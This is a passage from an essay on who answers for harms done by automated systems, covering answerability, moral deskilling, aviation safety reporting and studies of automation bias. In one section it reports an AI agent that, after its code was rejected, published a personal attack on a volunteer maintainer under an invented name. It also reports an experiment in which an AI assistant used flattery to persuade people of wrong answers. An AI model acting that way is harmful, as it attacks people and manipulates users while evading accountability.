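Kiener thinks answerability is different, because people can take it on by saying so, before or after any harm occurs, much as a patient permits an operation by consenting to it. If a hospital's booking program loses a referral although everyone took reasonable care, the medical director can tell the patient that she will answer for it, without admitting any wrongdoing. From then on, the patient is entitled to question her and expect proper replies.

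This relies on volunteers, and an organisation with something to hide is unlikely to produce one. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, gives a reason why some people shouldn't wait to be asked. The designers of an autonomous system are far removed from the harm it eventually does, and each contributed only a little, so it may be wrong to blame any of them. Goetze argues that they can still be "morally entangled", meaning that their connection to the system makes the harm partly theirs to deal with. Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window may have done nothing wrong, but they go next door and apologise, and the neighbour would rightly think less of them if they only said they hadn't thrown the ball. Kiener (2025) develops his idea of strict answerability in a book centred on a similar case, Bernard Williams's lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own.

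It is hard to say how far entanglement extends. A programmer who wrote one small component years ago has some connection to every product that uses it, but most people would expect much less from that programmer than from the head of the company. An organisation could also exploit the idea. Conscientious junior staff are probably the most likely to feel entangled, and a company could let them apologise while its executives stay quiet. This would create another moral crumple zone, though here the staff would be taking the blame voluntarily.

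### An owner without authority

Even a willing owner may be unable to do what the role requires. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) call it "nominal responsibility" when a person is formally responsible for a system but has no real authority over it. This is one of 20 conditions in their framework of "constitutive unaccountability", which they drew from 15 papers and interviews with 27 people who work on AI. By "constitutive" they mean that while these conditions last, nobody is available who could fill the role, not just that it is harder to hold someone to account.

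They compare this role to a company director's. Knowing everything about a business doesn't make someone its director. An institution has to appoint them, and it appoints people it expects to be able to do the job. An organisation can give someone the title of "owner" in the same way. But an owner who can't find out why the system acted as it did, and can't change it or switch it off, has the title without the means to do the job.

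Nguyen and colleagues test the framework on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents on one's own computer. In February 2026 one of these agents submitted code to matplotlib, a popular library for the programming language Python. After the volunteer who maintained the library rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its accounts were in an invented person's name, and for more than a week nobody could identify who was running it.

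If the creator of OpenClaw had promised in advance to answer for every agent that used the program, he still could not have stopped this one. The project has no central off switch, and its licence, which also disclaims all liability, lets people keep using the code even if he objects. His promise would have had some value, because the volunteer could have asked him why the program's default instructions included "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". But only the person running the agent could have said what it had been set up to do, or shut it down.

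The framework's name overstates what the research shows. Nguyen and colleagues accept that organisations can remove some of the conditions with ordinary measures, such as a clear allocation of duties, and that others would need new laws or incentives. Only a few are permanent, such as a machine's inability to feel punishment, and these matter only to someone who wants to hold the machine itself responsible. They also write that the person who deployed the OpenClaw agent could have prevented the attack. So somebody was to blame, and the volunteer's problem was that he didn't know who.

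The evidence for nominal responsibility is thin, consisting of three passages in the papers and three in the interviews. But Nguyen and colleagues are right to ask whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene. A hospital could find out by asking the owner of its booking program to suspend it for a day. If she needs permission from two committees and the supplier, they control the program, even though she gets the complaints about it.

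### Can everyone blame the organisation?

The main objection to this position is that it could excuse everybody. If the organisation decides who answers, each person in it can blame the organisation. Case managers can point to their targets, the managers who set the targets can point to the budget, and executives can point to their competitors. Reinhart (2022) adds in *The many-hands and many-causes problems* that the harm in a large project may come from a combination of factors nobody anticipated, which gives each person a further excuse.

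The Flight 447 verdict shows why this worry is serious. Madec said the crash could have been avoided if each company "had fully grasped the seriousness of the failure". But a company can grasp something only if its people do. The defendants were two companies, and a small fine on a company gives its engineers and managers little reason to think they personally should have acted.

The best reply is that an organisation's responsibility doesn't remove anyone else's. An airline can be responsible for poor training while the manager who cut the training is responsible for cutting it. Looking at the organisation therefore adds to the people who have to answer, by bringing in those who chose the system, set the targets or ignored earlier failures. What each person has to answer for depends on the power they had. A case manager who could lose her job for missing a target has a partial excuse that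 the executive who set the target doesn't have. But the case manager may still have to explain why she told nobody that patients were going home too early.

This reply depends on being able to find out who decided what. Green's procedure would help, because officials would have to justify a program in public before using it, and their reasons would be on record when something went wrong. The Flight 447 prosecutors had to reconstruct such decisions years after the crash, and prove that the companies had been negligent and that this had caused the deaths. Most people harmed by a machine-assisted decision don't have a prosecutor, and have to rely on whatever records the organisation kept and will show them.

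## The case that responsibility is a habit a culture must keep up

Records help only if the people who kept them noticed that something was wrong and were willing to write it down. Writers in the fifth camp focus on abilities like these. They think control and clear roles are not enough, because someone also has to judge what a situation calls for, explain that judgment, and object when an order or a figure is wrong. People learn to do this from one another and get worse at it when nobody expects it of them.

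*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre's sniper team was watching Taliban routes near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan when a girl of five or six came towards them with some goats. She was acting as a spotter for Taliban fighters. The laws of war counted her as a combatant, so the team could lawfully have shot her. The soldiers knew the facts, had full control and had a clear rule, but nobody suggested shooting her, even when they later discussed what else they might have done.

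### Learning to judge by judging

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that soldiers could lose this kind of judgment. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she calls the loss "moral deskilling", adapting a term sociologists use for what happens to factory workers when a machine makes their craft redundant.

Her argument begins with Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice. An honest person has to want to tell the truth and also know whom to tell, when, and how much, which they learn by telling the truth in many different situations. Having this skill doesn't guarantee virtue, since a person may not bother to use it, but even someone who means well will often do the wrong thing without it. If machines take over decisions that soldiers used to make, soldiers will have fewer chances to develop the skill through practice.

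This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human in the loop. Vallor imagines a program that defends government networks and needs a person's approval for each counterattack. To be fit to overrule the program, that person needs to have made many similar decisions, seen how they turned out and heard from people with more experience. Because the program now makes those decisions, the first supervisors can draw on ones they made before it was introduced, but their successors will only have approved or refused its requests.

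Vallor also thinks the loss would matter even if machines decided as well as people or better, because moral skill is valuable in itself. This is harder to accept, because civilians in a war zone would probably not want an army to switch off a safer weapon to preserve its soldiers' moral skill. Vallor concedes that fewer civilian deaths would have to count in a machine's favour. The point about supervisors applies to anyone who wants a person to be able to catch the machine's mistakes, whether or not moral skill is valuable in itself.

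She accepts that whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question, and so far there is little evidence about moral skills. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covered 937 papers. Those on moral deskilling were mostly conceptual, though one classroom study found a modest effect. The review looked only for harm, so it probably missed little evidence of it. Researchers have measured some loss of clinical skill among doctors who use AI, but a clinical skill such as finding a growth on a scan is different from a moral skill such as noticing that a patient is too frightened to ask a question.

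There is better evidence that people will give up the practice if they can. Hüholt and Szech, in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 participants who faced a real moral decision. Participants delegated the decision significantly more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. This supports the first step of Vallor's argument, that machines will take away occasions for judgment, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgment got worse.

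Hovd thinks Vallor misunderstands where moral skill comes from. Vallor's argument seems to require that soldiers can learn military virtue only in war. If that were true, civilians could not judge what an army does, and a parliament should not oversee one. Most modern soldiers also see too little combat to learn much from it. Hovd's counterexample is Hugh Thompson, one of Vallor's own heroes. Thompson was an American helicopter pilot who came upon US soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai in 1968 and landed his aircraft between the soldiers and the people fleeing them. He grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around them in Georgia, and he was a boy scout and active in his church. Hovd asks why someone with that upbringing could not supervise autonomous weapons well.

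He probably could, if he knew what they were doing. Thompson recognised the massacre because he was flying over it, but a supervisor watching hundreds of drones on a screen might see only a count of targets. So Hovd is right that people bring moral character from the rest of their lives, but they still need practice recognising when a particular job calls for it. A kind and honest person who becomes an insurer's medical director still has to learn how to spot a misleading file.

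Hovd proposes that deskilling happens mainly to institutions. It doesn't much matter if knowledge that used to be in a sergeant's head is now in a procedure or a design, so long as the army as a whole can still act on it. We should worry when an institution loses the ability to act on that knowledge.

### Having something at stake

Vallor's later work with the philosopher Tillmann Vierkant focuses less on the individual's skill and more on the people who maintain it. They argue in *Find the Gap* that the usual debate is wrong to focus on who knew and who had control. Psychologists have found that people often don't know why they acted, and that hunger, tiredness and prejudice affect them without their noticing. If a lack of knowledge and control removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

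Vallor and Vierkant draw on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think that we hold one another responsible partly to make one another more responsible in future. On this view, responsibility is more like a skill that a person has to keep up, such as mountain biking, than a fixed trait, such as lactose intolerance. We learn how we are doing from other people's anger, hurt and gratitude. This works only if those reactions can affect us, so it depends on what Vallor and Vierkant call mutual vulnerability. The person who was harmed is vulnerable to the one who acted, who is in turn vulnerable to shame, loss of trust and the harmed person's claims.

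A machine can't be hurt or ashamed, and nothing a patient says to it will make it care more about the next patient. Vallor and Vierkant think the people around the machine are the bigger problem, because organisations often put them in positions where nobody can call them to account.

They compare two wrong diagnoses, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In one, a clinician makes the mistake and can't say why, even afterwards. She and the patient still know that she has to answer for it, and the patient's distress may make her check her next guess with a colleague. In the other, an automated system makes the diagnosis from test results the patient uploads. A doctor occasionally checks samples of the system's work, as part of a team with engineers and data scientists, and none of them has met the patient. It is unclear who should answer for the mistake, and each team member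 could reasonably think it was somebody else. If a doctor had invented, built and deployed the system alone, that doctor would clearly have to answer for the error, even without understanding it any better. So a lack of knowledge can't be why responsibility is unclear in the second case.

Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing stranded passengers after an automated system has rebooked them. The agent can see how upset they are but can't change anything or find out much. Ten years earlier, an agent could have phoned someone and argued for a passenger. Now the passengers know it would be unfair to blame the agent, and the agent has lost the chance to act well in a situation that calls for it.

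Frances Walter's nurses were as powerless as the desk agent, while the medical director could decide without facing her. An insurer could require whoever ends a patient's coverage to speak to the patient first. It would be harder to call someone recovered while she was explaining that she couldn't get to the bathroom, though some directors would read out a script, and one who made 40 such calls a day might stop listening.

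Vallor and Vierkant admit they have a diagnosis but only part of a solution. They also don't say how much vulnerability is enough. A doctor who fears ruin may hide a mistake from the patient, much as workers at Toyota hid faults when the company punished them.

### Magnifica Humanitas

Pope Leo XIV reaches some of the same conclusions from Catholic teaching. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a formal teaching letter addressed to the whole Church, is about "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the anniversary of an 1891 letter on industrial labour that began modern Catholic social teaching.

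In paragraphs 99 to 107, he argues that people have to bear responsibility because machines bear none. It must be clear who is responsible at every stage, which would include those who design a system and those who choose to rely on it. He adds that a system that seems neutral makes it hard to object, and that communities must be able to question a technology and slow its adoption.

The other camps mostly overlook the point about neutrality. A patient who thinks an official dislikes her can say so, and other people will understand the complaint. A figure of 16.6 days seems to come from nobody, and its decimal point makes it look like a measurement. To object, she would have to dispute the records of patients she has never seen. People who can't tell what there is to object to may stop objecting, even if they have a formal right of appeal.

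Leo's reasons are partly theological. The encyclical bases the Church's social teaching on the belief that human beings are made in the image of God, and then turns to their equal dignity. Someone who doesn't share that belief can still accept most of the argument. The claim that a system's apparent neutrality discourages objection is about psychology, and researchers could test it. Defining responsibility at every stage is a practical answer to the problem of many hands. The claim about communities fits subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves, but a secular democrat could defend the claim equally well. Green's proposal to require a public body's approval before an agency adopts an algorithm would give communities some of this power.

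The theology matters most to the claim that machines bear no responsibility. Sparrow's argument about punishment and Vallor and Vierkant's argument about vulnerability support that claim for machines that feel nothing, but they leave open whether a machine that could suffer or be ashamed could be responsible. People who think responsibility belongs only to creatures made in God's image can rule out such a machine in advance, but they need that religious premise to do so.

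### Reporting one's own mistakes

Aviation is a good test of whether people can create such habits deliberately. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

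The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over the reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics write to NASA about mistakes or hazards. Analysts with experience of flying or air traffic control read each report, phone the author if something is unclear, and alert the FAA if the danger looks serious. They then remove the names and add the account to a public database.

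The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish the people who write them. It can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the violation within ten days, didn't commit it deliberately and has had no recorded violation in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows someone isn't competent to do the job.

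Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports of mistakes a year until a 2001 law promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment. In the first year afterwards, they filed more than 900. They can hardly have started making sixty times as many mistakes, so the law must have changed what they were willing to admit.

It is harder to show that the reports made flying safer. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1970s, but airlines also got better engines, simulators and instruments. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Nobody can say how many accidents the device prevented and how many the reports did.

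Removing the names encourages active responsibility, but it also makes pilots less answerable to the people at risk. The passengers on a plane that nearly hit a mountain will probably never hear about it, and couldn't question the pilot if they did. This seems fair for a near miss, where nobody has been hurt, but it would be bad for patients like Frances Walter, who need to know who decided and why. The scheme excludes accidents, which suggests that the FAA saw this difference.

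### Speaking up in the cockpit

In December 1978, a United crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned that fuel was running low, but neither insisted that they land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The investigators recommended training captains to take more account of their crews and crews to be more assertive. United started a course in 1981, and the FAA later made such training, usually called crew resource management, compulsory for large airlines.

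A crew typically flies a whole simulated trip in which something goes wrong, and then discusses how they worked together, often with a video of the flight. Junior pilots practise getting the captain's attention, stating the problem, proposing what to do and asking the captain to agree. Near Portland this would have meant saying how many minutes of fuel were left and proposing to land at once. Captains still have the final say, but they practise asking for objections before they decide.

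Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators and sometimes in flight. The reviewers could not establish whether it prevented accidents, because accidents are too rare for most airlines to compare their numbers before and after the training. Individual accidents provide mixed evidence. In 1989 a United airliner lost all its hydraulic controls, and the crew, with help from an off-duty instructor, steered it to Sioux City, Iowa, using only the engines. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived, and the captain gave the training much of the credit. But European airlines were also training crews this way long before Air France Flight 447 crashed, and in that case training in how to talk couldn't make up for sticks that didn't show each pilot what the other was doing.

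Unlike the reporting scheme, the training protects nobody from punishment. The FAA can still suspend a reckless pilot, and an airline can still discipline a captain who ignores a warning. A first officer who annoys a captain by speaking up has to rely on the airline for support.

Both programmes changed how people behaved, which is what the fifth camp needs to show. They also support Hovd, because neither relied on unusually brave pilots. The FAA gave up some of its power to punish, NASA provided somewhere safe to report, and airlines paid for days in the simulator. Pilots had a strong reason to cooperate, since they would be on the plane if it crashed. Nobody at an insurance company is hurt when a patient goes home too soon, so an insurer could copy the whole arrangement and get much less from it.

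### Bad judges, soft measures and borrowed courage

This position can make human judgment sound better than it is. The soldiers whom Thompson tried to stop at My Lai were using their own judgment, and they murdered between 347 and 504 people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines might fight more ethically than people because they feel no anger, fear or desire for revenge. Vallor's best reply is to automate the decisions that people consistently make terribly, and to leave people plenty of chances to practise judgment elsewhere. Machines could also help them practise, for example by pointing out a civilian whom a soldier has missed.

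That still leaves the cases in which a machine is somewhat better than a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving people some of these tasks anyway, and accepting "minor inefficiencies" so that they keep their skills. In a hospital, this could mean that a patient gets a worse decision so that a doctor can keep their skills. Hospitals already accept something like this when they let trainees operate, but an experienced surgeon stands beside the trainee, and patients can ask who will operate. Organisations would also have to choose which skills to protect. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that people may always delegate the same kind of task first and so lose one narrow skill completely. It suggests that people reflect on how their own abilities are changing, but this remedy is weak because someone who has lost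 the ability to notice something will have trouble noticing the loss.

Culture is also hard to measure. A rise in reports can mean more mistakes or more honesty, and staff can learn which answers to give in a survey. A regulator can't order people to have integrity, but it can order an organisation to train them, provide a protected reporting channel and reply to each report, and it can check whether this happens. An inspector could ask a health insurer how many times last year a case manager objected to a discharge date, and how many of those objections changed the date. If none did, the promises in the company's values statement hardly matter.

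The most serious objection is that treating responsibility as a matter of culture lets an employer pass its own duty to its staff. A company can hold a workshop on ethical courage, leave its targets as they were, and, when a patient is harmed, ask why nobody spoke up. More training in moral judgment would have made the position of NaviHealth's case managers more painful without changing their targets.

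The sociologist Harry Braverman, who made the idea of deskilling famous, was writing about this kind of power. Hovd explains that Braverman cared less about how much skill a society had than about who controlled the work, and that he thought managers were taking that control from workers. Vallor and Vierkant's desk agent has the same problem. The agent needs the phone number of someone who can put a passenger on another flight, and only the airline can provide it.

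## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

People can correct a machine's mistake only if they notice it. A phone number would help the airline's desk agent only if the agent realised that a booking was wrong, and the medical director who could overrule nH Predict had to spot its errors first. The same is true of anyone whom the third camp wants to keep in control of a machine. Sterz and colleagues list knowledge among the things a reviewer needs, but a reviewer who knows that a tool sometimes fails may still miss a failure in the file on the screen. Psychologists have spent decades studying how well people spot such failures, first in control rooms and flight simulators and more recently with chatbots.

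### Missing an error and following one

*Automation complacency* means monitoring a usually reliable machine too little to notice its failures. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Suppose a pharmacy's computer warns of dangerous drug combinations and recommends doses. A pharmacist who has stopped reading prescriptions closely, because the computer usually catches problems, is complacent. A pharmacist who halves a dose because the computer recommends it, without checking the patient's record, shows automation bias.

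A pharmacist makes an error of omission by missing a dangerous combination that the computer also missed, and an error of commission by dispensing a wrong dose that the computer recommended. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link missing advice to complacency and wrong advice to bias, though other researchers count both errors as automation bias. Unlike a wrong recommendation, a missed combination gives the pharmacist nothing on the screen to question.

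### The arithmetic of checking

People tend to focus where their attention is useful, and checking a reliable machine rarely turns up an error. Suppose a reviewer gets 200 cases in an eight-hour day. If the tool is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who checks every case will find an average of four errors a day, or one every two hours. If the tool is right 99.8% of the time, the reviewer has to check an average of 500 cases over 20 hours to find one error.

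The reviewer also gets little warning that their attention has slipped. Someone who approves every case without reading it will still be right 99.8% of the time, and may go for days without letting a mistake through.

The more accurate tool can do less harm on average even if its reviewer catches no errors. If the reviewer of the 98% tool catches three errors out of four, one error a day gets through. If the reviewer of the 99.8% tool catches none, two errors get through every five days. But each of the two people harmed had the same right to a proper review as anyone else, and the file will show that a human approved the decision.

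*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this trap in process plants, where operators watch over automatic controls. Designers often see operators as unreliable and try to automate their jobs away, but the operators still have to do whatever couldn't be automated and watch the machine. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

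A company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster and consider more information than the operator can, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, the controls may keep the pressure steady until they can no longer compensate, so the operator notices the problem too late. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has only been watching has to take over without that feel.

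The half-hour limit comes from people watching screens where almost nothing happens, so it doesn't apply directly to a reviewer who reads a new file every few minutes. That reviewer has trouble because the rare wrong file looks much like the others. Bainbridge's final irony does apply here. She wrote that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because those people so seldom have to step in. Mica Endsley argued in Ergonomics (2023) that the original warnings still hold for AI, and that AI adds new problems because it takes over thinking as well as physical control.

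### Eighty students and a false fire alarm

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999. They had 80 students fly a simple simulator, using a joystick to follow a moving target and pressing buttons when they passed certain points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told everyone that the map and gauges were always right, and warned the students with the aid that it sometimes made mistakes.

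Skitka gives the results in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the project. There were 100 events over a little more than an hour, and the aid failed to announce six of them. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41%, while students who had only the instruments missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these instructions 3.92 times on average, or 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

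These students underestimated the aid. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. So someone can underrate a machine in general and still follow its advice in a particular case. The aid did help them overall, since they responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. But the mistakes it caused came in the cases where the human was supposed to be the safeguard. In a follow-up with another 144 students, giving the pilot a co-pilot to help watch the instruments made no significant difference.

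Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar test of pilots, who may care more about crashing than students in a laboratory do. They flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747. During preparation, they were reminded that they could check five signs of an engine fire besides the computer's message. The computer then announced a fire that didn't exist, and virtually all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

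The pilots therefore knew the right rule and broke it. A pilot might do this because they never looked at the other signs, because they looked and decided to trust the computer over them, or because they looked without taking them in. Pilots who chose to trust the computer can be asked to defend that judgment, but those who looked without taking the signs in have no reason to give and may sincerely insist that they checked. An organisation whose only evidence of review is a ticked box can't tell which of these happened.

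Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the machine for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't cure it. They concluded that complacency and bias overlap, because attention plays a central part in both. This makes complacency look more like a result of workload than a defect of character. Someone with three urgent jobs has to neglect something, and neglecting a machine that has worked all year is sensible unless it fails that day.

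### Radiologists and a made-up AI

Doctors who read scans have a skill that the students lacked, and they know what a mistake can cost. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. In fact there was no such system, and the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

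| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch called it surprising that even the highly experienced radiologists were affected. But the table probably makes the harm look larger than it was, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with reading a scan alone. Part of each gap is the help that people got from right suggestions.

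Two studies that also asked for an unaided judgment found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without an AI's marks. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced doctors called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced doctors did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few doctors in each group, one unusually stubborn expert could have accounted for much of the difference between the groups.

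Experience seems to help specialists recognise a machine's wrong answers, but it may help less with problems the machine fails to mention. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, cite evidence that more experienced pilots made more errors of omission, perhaps because they had spent thousands of hours in cockpits where the automation worked. They also argue that deferring to a machine is wrong even when it causes no error, because an operator in a high-stakes job has a duty to exercise judgment. On their view, a radiologist who accepts a correct suggestion without looking at the scan has still failed the patient.

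### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton business school, gave this behaviour a new name, "cognitive surrender". They define it as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, and contrast it with using a calculator for one step of a problem while continuing to reason about the rest. They ran three experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, and analysed 9,593 answers from 1,372 people.

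Participants answered seven puzzles of a kind that tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In a famous example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult ChatGPT as much as they liked on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

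In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points on puzzles where the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 where it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers from the chatbot rose.

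In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but it didn't clearly change how selectively they followed the advice. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy without a time limit was 80% when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong. With the time limit, accuracy was 71% and 12%.

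In the third experiment, 450 people took part, and about half of them received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. This made them much better at rejecting bad advice. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they overrode it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without bonuses or feedback. Each participant also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, which gives a rough baseline for the others:

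| | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when it was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bottom row is less encouraging than the doubled rate of overriding. People with bonuses and feedback solved many more puzzles by themselves, so they had more to lose from bad advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 points for people without bonuses or feedback. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with bonuses and feedback got 63% of the puzzles correct with the chatbot available and 64% without it, even though they knew it made mistakes and had good reason to check. People without bonuses or feedback did gain on average, even from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, because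 its right answers helped them more than its wrong ones hurt.

Shaw and Nave also pooled every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer. They count 73.2% of these as cognitive surrender because the person gave the same wrong answer. In 19.7% the person overrode the chatbot and was right, and in 7.1% the person overrode it but was still wrong. The 73.2% is probably too high. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one that people find tempting, and more than half of the unaided answers in the first experiment were wrong, so some participants would have given the same answer without the chatbot. The experiments recorded what people answered but not whether they had thought about it first. The drop in accuracy is much better evidence of harm, because Shaw and Nave randomized whether the chatbot would be right.

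Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. A deployer could try to choose such people as reviewers, but they would still have limited time for each of their 200 cases.

The rise in confidence may do as much damage as the errors, because someone who feels sure has no reason to ask for help. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed their rating of a scan because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A 2026 experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness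 to say "I don't know"*, found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. "I don't know" is often the most useful answer a reviewer can give, because it sends the case to someone who can find out.

### When nobody learns the right answer

In the third experiment, the people with bonuses also learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how much this matters. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. In the early conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers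 then measured whether it could still persuade people.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether to trust the assistant. An assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they did not see the correct answer, they did not learn that an assistant was unreliable, even after four conversations in which it was wrong every time. That assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the one with the perfect record 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

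People usually trusted the assistants at first and stopped only when evidence showed that the assistants were wrong. The assistants were also more persuasive than humans, at 83% against 65% in the experiment that compared them. Conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. A chatbot that can argue for its number and compliment the reviewer will presumably be harder to overrule than nH Predict, which could only print a number.

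Many reviewers don't get this kind of feedback. If an insurer's medical director ends a patient's coverage too early, the patient may pay the bill or go home, and the director may hear nothing more about it. Most of the refusals the inspector general reviewed were never appealed, and the ruling in Frances Walter's case came more than a year late, by which time the director had presumably decided many other cases. Reviewers' judgment is unlikely to improve much under those conditions.

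### Trusting the machine too little

People also ignore machines that are right. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake often stopped using it, even when it would have done better than their own judgment. They called this "algorithm aversion." A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, lists algorithm aversion and automation bias as reasons to doubt that a doctor and an AI will reliably catch each other's mistakes.

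In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants without bonuses who used the chatbot once or never got 48% of the puzzles right when its answer was correct, while those who used it more got 77%. The people who kept to their own reasoning avoided the chatbot's mistakes but also missed most of its help. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated the aid's accuracy, although they followed too many of its mistakes.

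Checking the machine adds work even when the person's judgment is good. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. She also knew of a plant where managers had to stay through the night shift, or the operators would switch the controls to manual.

So telling reviewers to be more sceptical isn't enough. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning can miss a cancer, and someone who overrules a machine owes an explanation just as much as someone who follows it. Reviewers need to know when to disagree, and in most of these experiments people could have worked that out only by doing the task themselves. If reviewers have time to do that in every case, the organisation saves little by using the machine.

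### From puzzles to patients

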